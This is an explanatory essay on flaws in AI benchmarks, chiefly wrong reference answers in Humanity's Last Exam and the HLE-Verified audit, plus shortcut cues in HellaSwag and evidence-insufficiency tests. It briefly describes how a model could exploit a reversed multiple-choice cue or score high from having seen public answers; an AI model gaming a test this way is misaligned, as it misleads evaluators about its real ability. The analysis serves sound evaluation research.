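*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, many at the level of specialist research. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded these against a set of criteria and gave feedback, and the final questions were chosen in a second round of review.

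This filter is much stricter than SimpleQA's, so wrong reference answers are a greater danger. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models failed all of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. The reviewers would have had to catch these in subjects where few people can check an answer.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam evidently missed many flawed questions. After several outside audits reported problems, a team at Alibaba rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside specialists assessed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of specialists independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle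 the remaining 689.

The other 73% of the exam did not necessarily have wrong answers. Some revisions may have changed only the written solutions, which don't affect scoring and account for 10 of the 19 kinds of defect on the team's list. Many of the 689 unsettled questions may be fine but need expertise the team lacked.

The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, those questions made up roughly a fifth to a third of the exam.

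The gains might overstate the improvement, because models helped find the errors and suggest repairs. A reviewer is more likely to look for a mistake in a question when several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference than when they agree with a wrong reference. The experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score well below 100% on the original exam. If a fifth of the reference answers were wrong, it would score about 80%. A higher score would suggest that the model had made the same mistakes as the question writers or had seen their answers. The organizers keep a private set of questions to detect models that have learned the public ones. Recent scores are hard to interpret unless the developer states which version of the exam the model took.

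The multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam could also contain a reversed cue. Suppose a question has five options and all the models tested prefer the same one. The benchmark's acceptance rule admits the question only if that option is wrong, so a later model that recognized the usual favorite could rule it out and raise its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. *HLE-Verified* doesn't show whether models benefit from this cue, because it looked for errors rather than shortcuts.

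### Lessons for tests with a passage

SimpleQA's question writers could make a model fail by asking about an obscure fact. Models that can search the web get almost everything right, so the benchmark's difficulty is weak evidence about reading ability. In a reading test, the passage supplies the fact, so a writer has to make the question or the reasoning difficult instead.

The problem of wrong reference answers does carry over, but it should be easier to fix, since someone without a doctorate can check an answer against the passage. SimpleQA's rule that a second person must independently give the same answer would suit an adversarial reading test. Applied literally, though, it would have discarded around 40% of AdversarialQA's questions, including many sound ones, because a randomly chosen validator gave exactly the writer's answer to only about 60%. Accepting answers that mean the same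 thing would save some of the sound questions.

AdversarialQA has no answer options, so it mostly avoids the shortcuts they create, except in comparison questions that name both candidates. Adversarial filtering does not reliably protect tests that do have options. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, was filtered this way to remove giveaways from the wrong endings. Chandak and colleagues' classifier still chose the correct ending 87% of the time after seeing only the endings. It reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that another team had selected to reduce such problems.

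Tests of whether a passage contains enough evidence have a related weakness, because someone has to create the cases where it doesn't. The systems that Han and colleagues evaluated distinguished original passages from altered ones 73% to 99.8% of the time. A model that didn't use the connections between passages did about as well as the best of these systems, so even a near-perfect score didn't prove reasoning across passages.

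Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, showed that models learn such construction cues in training. In their task, a model decides whether a passage supports a scientific claim, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. When they trained DeBERTa on examples where a placeholder stood in for missing evidence, it recognized new placeholders perfectly. But it failed on all 54 examples whose passages people had confirmed were related to the claim but insufficient, usually answering that they supported it. Training on related but insufficient passages raised its success rate to 69%.

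Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger general-purpose model, handled the difficult cases well. After training on placeholders alone, it failed in the same way as DeBERTa in all five runs. Training it on a mixture of constructions avoided most of the damage.
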